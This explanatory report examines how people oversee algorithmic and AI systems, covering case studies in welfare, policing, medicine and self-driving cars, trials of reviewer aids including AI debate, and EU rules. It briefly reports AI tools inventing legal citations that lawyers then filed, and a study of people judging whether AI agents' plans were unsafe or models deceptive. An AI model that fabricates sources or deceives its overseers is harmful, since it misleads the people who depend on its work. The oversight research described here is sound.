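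Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, users also interrupt the agent more often, from about 5% of its work steps to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

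That could be a sensible way to supervise, but it works only for mistakes that people can see in time and undo. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more errors. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of a text by Anthropic's researchers, also notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

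### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A caseworker entered answers to a questionnaire, and the software added up points and recommended a profile. The caseworker made the final decision and had to give a reason only for changing the recommended profile. Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the recommended profiles (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*).

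Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were critical of the algorithm rather than blindly trusting it. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Some caseworkers instead adjusted the answers they entered until the software gave the profile they wanted. The log records these cases as agreement, so the override rate understates how often caseworkers disagreed. A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected influences such as policy and the organisations people work for.

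The Polish override rate also can't be compared with an error rate, because nobody knows how many profiles caseworkers should have changed. The ministry in charge set the boundaries between profiles to divide the unemployed in fixed proportions, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, without statistically analysing their needs or job prospects.

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, police officers fill in a questionnaire and a system called VioGén calculates her risk of further violence, on a five-level scale from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much protection she gets. Officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 doctoral thesis cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). A decade later, officials gave about the same figure in a New York Times report, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told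 police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas, which audits algorithms, doesn't give the number of cases behind the 95%. In one passage it describes the figure as the share of officers who left the score unchanged, which would be a different finding from a share of cases. Officers could only raise the risk level, so the 5% leaves out cases where an officer thought the risk was lower than calculated.

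The officers' training covered overruling the system when the evidence called for it. The official police guide, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as a probabilistic estimate to help the professional decide. Workload may have mattered more than these instructions, since Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their work.

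Officers appear to have accepted many low scores for women who were later harmed again. The Spanish interior ministry says that about 8% of women at the negligible risk level and 14% at the low level reported being harmed again. In 2021, 45% of active cases were at the negligible level and 42% were at the low level. Together, these figures imply that roughly 9.5% of all the women had one of the two lowest scores and were harmed again. An officer with perfect foresight would have raised all of those scores, about twice as many as officers changed in total.

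Some women, though, will be harmed even if "low" accurately describes their risk. To show that officers were careless, researchers would need to know what evidence each officer had at the time and whether it pointed to greater danger.

The Star reports that 55 of the 98 murdered women in a judicial review had been assessed as negligible or low risk. The assessments still seem to have been better than chance. About 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those levels, and the other 13%, at medium risk or above, account for 44% of the reviewed killings. On these figures, a woman at the higher levels was roughly five times as likely to be killed as one at the lower levels, even though she got more protection. The comparison is rough because the killings come from several years and the case numbers from one.

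All of these figures describe the old system. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025), and the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025) introduced a new protocol for a successor, VioGén-2.

### Catching faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that people can catch a system's errors at work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" each report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that someone will report the family again. When the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the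 tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity to study the use of wrong scores, because it would be unethical to introduce such errors as an experiment on families.

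De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
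| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

The workers were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. The 66% includes mistaken labels, so workers must have followed correct labels more than nine percentage points more often than mistaken ones. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

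The tool changed which families workers chose to investigate. Before its introduction, they screened in 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71% of the cases with that label. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience mattered, but could not test each factor separately. The tool displayed only a score, without the data behind it. Showing the data might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they did not need to check the original records.

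Workers who disagreed with a faulty score could still be wrong about the child, because the "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated from the right data, and the model makes mistakes too. The investigations provide a partial check on the workers' judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers had generally picked out families that an investigator also thought needed help.

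The results are less reassuring about scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, workers treated these cases much like those with correct scores. They also investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. The study can't show how many of those investigations the label caused, because the researchers couldn't recreate the fault for calls from before the tool and so couldn't estimate what workers would have done without the label.

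In most of the laboratory experiments, people had much less information to check the advice against than the call workers did. A triage nurse who can examine the patient is in a similar position to the call workers, and may notice that the model has received the wrong blood pressure. A manager who sees only a monthly summary of the model's scores can't notice such an error. New nurses who have never worked without the model might also do worse than the Allegheny workers, who were all used to judging cases for themselves.

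### Why doctors reject drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, mostly by following fixed rules. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode these warnings at rates between 49% and 96%.

Many overrides of software alerts are justified. In *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care*, Saul Weingart and colleagues (2003) found that doctors overrode 91% of allergy alerts and 89% of alerts about serious interactions. Reviewers of a sample judged more than a third of the alerts inappropriate. Three patients in the sample were harmed by a drug after an override and none after a doctor followed the alert, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Weingart and colleagues concluded that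 the software was set to give alerts too readily.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. That rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate, which reviewers judged separately for a sample of them.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
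|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Prescribers overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. This may be because people who see many useless alerts start to dismiss useful ones too.

The override rates alone can't establish this. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017), a study of 112 primary care clinicians, provides better evidence. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Acceptance also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose, though repeats are less likely to contain anything new. Clinicians didn't become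 less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, so repetition seems to matter more than the passage of time. But patients who set off many reminders tend to have complicated problems, and a clinician may have good reasons to set some aside.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals. Doctors accepted 29% of interaction alerts at the hospital that sorted them by severity, and 10% at the one that displayed them all alike. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital, against 34% at the second, but only because the first hospital's software didn't let doctors override them. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways. Even so, together with the earlier evidence, the comparison makes it likely that frequent false alarms cause people to reject some true ones. A triage model that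 labels too many patients as emergencies could therefore lead nurses to miss real emergencies that it had correctly identified.

### A fatal crash and invented citations

Accident reports can explain a failure of oversight in far more detail than a log can. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

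The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations because it was worried about false alarms. The system warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

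The operator of the Uber car had been looking down at a mobile phone before the crash. Investigators concluded that someone watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator's lapse was an omission error. The investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

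As with Challenger, one accident can't show how often operators looked away. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It could have checked a random sample of trips to estimate the rate of inattention before anyone was hurt.

Courts have a growing record of lawyers signing filings that cite cases invented by AI. This is another failure of oversight, because a lawyer's signature on a filing is a kind of sign-off. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about such filings, including those by people who represent themselves. An early entry is Mata v. Avianca from June 2023, in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and submitted fabricated cases to a New York court.

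The database had about 712 decisions by late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By June 4, 2026, it had 1,545 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), an increase of more than five entries a day on average. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison recalls that he had expected the publicity around the New York case to deter lawyers from making the same mistake.

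These lawyers didn't need to understand AI to catch the error, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists. The failures are therefore better evidence of whether people check an AI system's work than of how well they judge it when they do. The same is true of the Uber operator's failure, since the operator could have seen Herzberg by looking up.

But we can't calculate a failure rate from cases chosen because they failed. As Willison points out, the database contains only cases where a court confirmed that material was invented. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and filings in which a lawyer found the AI's mistake and removed it. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have used AI for, and 1,545 would be about 1% of 150,000 filings but about 0.01% of 15 million. The count could be rising because more people use AI, judges have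 learned to look for invented cases, or people check less.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools gave false or misleading information in 17% to 33% of their answers. The researchers could calculate this rate because they chose the questions and counted all the answers, but it doesn't measure how often lawyers missed the errors. To measure that, a court could take a random sample of filings, ask which ones involved AI, and look up every citation. The court would still miss errors that lawyers had corrected before filing, unless the lawyers also handed over their drafts.

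## Trials of aids for non-specialist reviewers

Reviewers who miss errors might do better with an aid, such as a display of the AI's confidence or a second AI that argues against the first. But an aid may only make reviewers more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. A useful aid reduces one kind of mistake, accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, without adding as many of the other.

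Few aids help people tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they judged whether it was correct.

### Confidence displays

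Confidence labels are meant to help reviewers decide which AI answers to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AI conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the answer (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was reversed.

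People mostly followed the confidence label on the advice. The researchers scored each kind of mistake, with a score above 1 meaning people made it more often than they avoided it. People were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the advice was labeled high-confidence (0.46) than low-confidence (0.14). They were more likely to keep a wrong answer despite right advice when the label was low-confidence (5.96) than high-confidence (0.53).

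The 20-point gain is close to a best case. In the puzzles that produced it, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, which no real model achieves. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so the puzzles with accurate labels may have been easier.

Real models are often overconfident, so an organisation might warn its staff about this. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a warning in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no help in judging the AI. The researchers told the other group whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. The table shows the results for people whose AI claimed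 80% confidence on average.

| | No help | Warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Rate of accepting wrong advice | 41% | 32% |
| Rate of rejecting right advice | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy gained from the advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, so accuracy hardly changed. The direction of these changes is clearer than their size, because the two rates don't seem to be simple shares of all wrong and all right advice. People also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. In both experiments, people gained about 12 points when the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Correcting the AI's confidence therefore looks more useful than warning people about it.

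Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be hard to use if it doesn't fit with what the reviewer knows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess.

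The researchers controlled which cards the players saw. Suppose the AI gives 60% for two piles, one 50% red and the other 70%. In one group, players tended to see more red cards from the 50% pile than from the 70% pile, so their impressions misled them about which was redder. Players in the other groups, whose impressions fitted better with the AI's numbers, were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a poor first guess. Adjusting the AI's numbers to fit the misled players' impressions helped with both kinds of mistake, but only by about 2 points each.

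### Explanations

An explanation should let a reviewer check the AI's reasoning instead of taking its answer on trust. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. Each student saw the AI's answers in one of four forms.

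| What students saw | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI-written explanations reduced both kinds of mistake. If an AI is right with probability *a*, and reviewers accept a share *r* of its right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

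*ar* + (1 − *a*)*c*

For the AI-written explanations, this is 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Of the 24-point improvement over the answer alone, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones.

Still, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, and they rejected about one in nine of its right answers. Someone who accepts every answer has an accuracy of *a*, the share the AI gets right. Reviewers who performed like these students would do better than that only if the AI were right less than about 81% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score 87%. People might well trust a better AI more, which would raise the share of right answers they accept (*r*) but probably lower the share of errors they correct (*c*).

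The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the answer made no clear difference. Students given written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. In a smaller study, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

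One reason may be that readers can compare a written explanation with a written argument line by line, but have to translate an explanation of shapes back into an image. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. That would fit both results. But the trials also used different AI models, so Cohen and colleagues can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. With only 20 students in each group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit on the puzzles.

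The LSAT trial also tested confidence displays more directly than the studies in the previous section, because one group saw the answer without a confidence display. Fregosi and colleagues and Li and colleagues showed all their participants some form of confidence, so they found only that an accurate display is better than a misleading one. In the LSAT trial, showing probabilities didn't help, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%.

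An AI's written reasoning may also make expertise less of a protection against the AI's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When they saw only its verdict, the tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the online participants in 75.5%. When they also saw its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

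Another option is to show reviewers an AI's evidence without its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the average worker 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers. Using the AI's confidence to decide which sentences to give to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing those people the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it further, to 91.3%.

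The evidence helped workers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning made them rely on it too much. But as the workers got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer made them perform worse. An aid that suits new staff may need to be changed or removed as they gain experience.

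### Judging first and prompts to reflect

Reviewers who have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's will notice if the two disagree. Psychologists call designs like this cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and consider alternatives. Other versions delay the AI's advice or prompt the reviewer to say why it might be wrong.

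In the best-known trial with AI, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations in 2021. One design made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, one made them wait for the advice, and one showed it only on request. People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often than people given explanations, but they disliked the most effective designs the most.

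Forcing designs don't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing designs made automation bias worse, and connects them with alert fatigue among doctors.

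Judging first could also make reviewers reject correct advice more often, because people who have committed to an answer may want to defend it. The experiments with logic puzzles and city photos can't show how large this effect is, because everyone in them judged first. A fair test would randomly assign some reviewers to see the advice straight away, and count how often reviewers reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

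First judgments also take time. If each takes 30 seconds, a department that sees 100 patients a day will spend another 50 minutes a day on them. Staff who find the step cumbersome may enter any answer to get to the advice, which would defeat the purpose of the design.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses, though the researchers didn't measure whether that caught more errors.

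### Training

Courses can teach people about AI, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. The largest difference was in understanding data. Scores for recognising persuasion by AI, a skill closer to what a reviewer needs, hardly differed (5.53 and 5.42).

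*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes more specific teaching. Courses could correct particular misconceptions, such as the belief that an AI's explanation faithfully describes how it reached its answer. They could also replace benchmark scores with plain summaries of what a system does well and badly. These ideas seem sensible, but the paper does not test them.

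Li and colleagues gave their participants a warning and some practice, in effect a very short course, after which they accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. A longer course that mainly teaches people that AI makes mistakes could easily have the same effect. Training may be one reason why the West Point cadets accepted less wrong advice than civilians, but nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. An employer could test whether training helps by randomly choosing which staff take a course first, then giving all staff the same mix of right and wrong outputs to review.

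### Debate between two AI models

People who can't check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each debater can win by exposing the other's false claims, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

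In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models debated questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive models made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Because only the debaters had the stories, some of the human judges' gain may have come from learning what was in them.

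Later trials found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid-19, judged claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to abandon right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultations, but the two formats didn't differ significantly in how often they corrected wrong answers. Judges were still overconfident after debates. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultations, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Sessions were slow, at about 11 minutes per claim.

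In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges assess claims about unfamiliar science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

Part of that rise only brought the judges up to the 50% they would have got by guessing. The final 57.6% was 53 of 92 people, which is not clearly better than chance. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, 190 of 324 people (59%) were right after the debate, up from 48% before it. Debate probably helped, but about two in five judges were still wrong.

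Combining several judges' votes worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. When AI models replaced the human judges, debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

### When reviewers have already seen the AI's answer

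In most approval work, unlike in consultancy, the AI is usually right. Reviewers expect its answer to be correct, so they may look for reasons to agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, the AI's actual accuracy.

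In one of two studies, 192 people answered four questions, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, like a one-round debate. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others. This difference could be due to chance, and neither group was more accurate than the AI.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. It also made people more cautious. On average, someone who started at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments, and to 83% without them. But people who read both arguments had a worse Brier score overall (0.376 against 0.329), because those who didn't deferred to an AI that was usually right.

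In the other study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. After reading the AI's answer to each one, they spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got an AI-written list of things to look up. The list didn't help (73% accuracy with it and 74% without), and experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

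The research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. The same happened in a later group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone might confirm one true detail in a wrong answer and take it as support for the whole answer.

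Confirmation bias may not be the full explanation, since misleading web pages could fool an unbiased reader too. Separating the two explanations would take a large group that did the same research without seeing the AI's answer, but only ten people did so. They also averaged 73%, though two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others.

More recent AI assistants can also make people worse at catching errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. One assistant offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the question into parts and suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high. The table gives the accuracy of three people's combined answer.

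| | No assistant | Several possible answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | about 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the questions the AI got right, by 7 points with one assistant and 12 with the other. But the share of unsafe plans they missed rose from about 10% to 19% with the assistant that offered several answers. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have seen almost no change. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the results.

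### Ranking the aids

The table ranks the aids by how strong the evidence is that they improve people's decisions.

| Aid | Evidence of better decisions | Closeness to real approval work |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Gains in three trials, mostly against an adviser that was wrong half the time | Moderate: real factual claims, but a choice between two prepared cases |
| Evidence without a verdict | Gain in one large study, which faded with practice | High: checking real AI output |
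| Judging first and reflection prompts | Less wrong advice accepted in some trials, no benefit or harm in others | Moderate: includes decisions about psychiatric risk |
| Written explanations | Large gain on law-school questions, none on visual puzzles | Low: mostly exam questions and puzzles |
| Confidence displays | Accurate ones beat misleading ones, but no clear gain over showing none | Low: puzzles, photos and cards |
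| Training | Higher literacy scores, with no demonstrated gain in decisions | Very low: mostly questionnaires |

Giving reviewers evidence without a verdict is the aid closest to real work. It is probably a better choice than debate for checking factual output, where reviewers can read the sources themselves. Debate suits questions that reviewers can't check, but it takes longer. Nobody has shown that people who judge a debate do better than people who accept the answers of a model that is usually right, and judges in the one-round version that Recchia and colleagues tested did not.

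None of these trials involved a manager deciding whether to deploy a whole system, so the ranking is a better guide for a triage nurse than for the person who approves the model.

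## Rules that rely on non-specialist approval

Laws and company policies already depend on people like the reviewers in these trials. The rules usually specify who should review and what powers they need, but rarely how many errors they must catch.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring, policing and emergency patient triage. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

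An on-screen warning might meet that last requirement, but awareness may not be enough. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them about it.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

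Article 26 would require a hospital to choose a qualified nurse or doctor to oversee its triage model, but it sets no qualifications for the manager who decides to buy the model. That manager may have the greater influence on how many patients the model harms.

Neither article defines success. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open problem to set standards for "effective" oversight, or for when overseers recognise automation bias. A hospital could test its staff by adding known errors to the model's output and counting how many they catch, but neither article requires this.

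These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending regulation, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage. AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, follows on 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Articles 14 and 26 among the amended articles.

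After those dates, a system is still exempt if the vendor had already put the same type and model on the market. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. For example, a private hospital could buy a triage model in 2029 and have none of these duties because the vendor sold the first copy in early 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the law firm Cooley gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

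The Act's duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the same amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee any individual a particular level of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Until the high-risk rules start, a hospital can comply by offering a course, whether or not anyone learns from it. The change may reduce protection less than it seems to, since there is little evidence that such courses improve decisions.

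### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

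Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies when a bank's model refuses a loan by itself, but generally not when a clerk makes the final decision with the model's advice. The bank therefore has a reason to add a clerk, whether or not the clerk catches any errors.

European regulators and courts have tried to close this gap. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities ruled out token human involvement and called for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. British law now uses a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement"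 (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

All of these tests are hard for outsiders to apply, because a bank's log shows only that the clerk agreed with the model, and even a careful clerk would usually agree with a good model.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that the campaign group EDRi (2026) criticised for weakening a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise among member states dropped this part of the plan. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the original wording remains in force.

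### Who approves a new AI model

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have written their own rules for releasing them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of specialists, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

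The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who had to share it with the board before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

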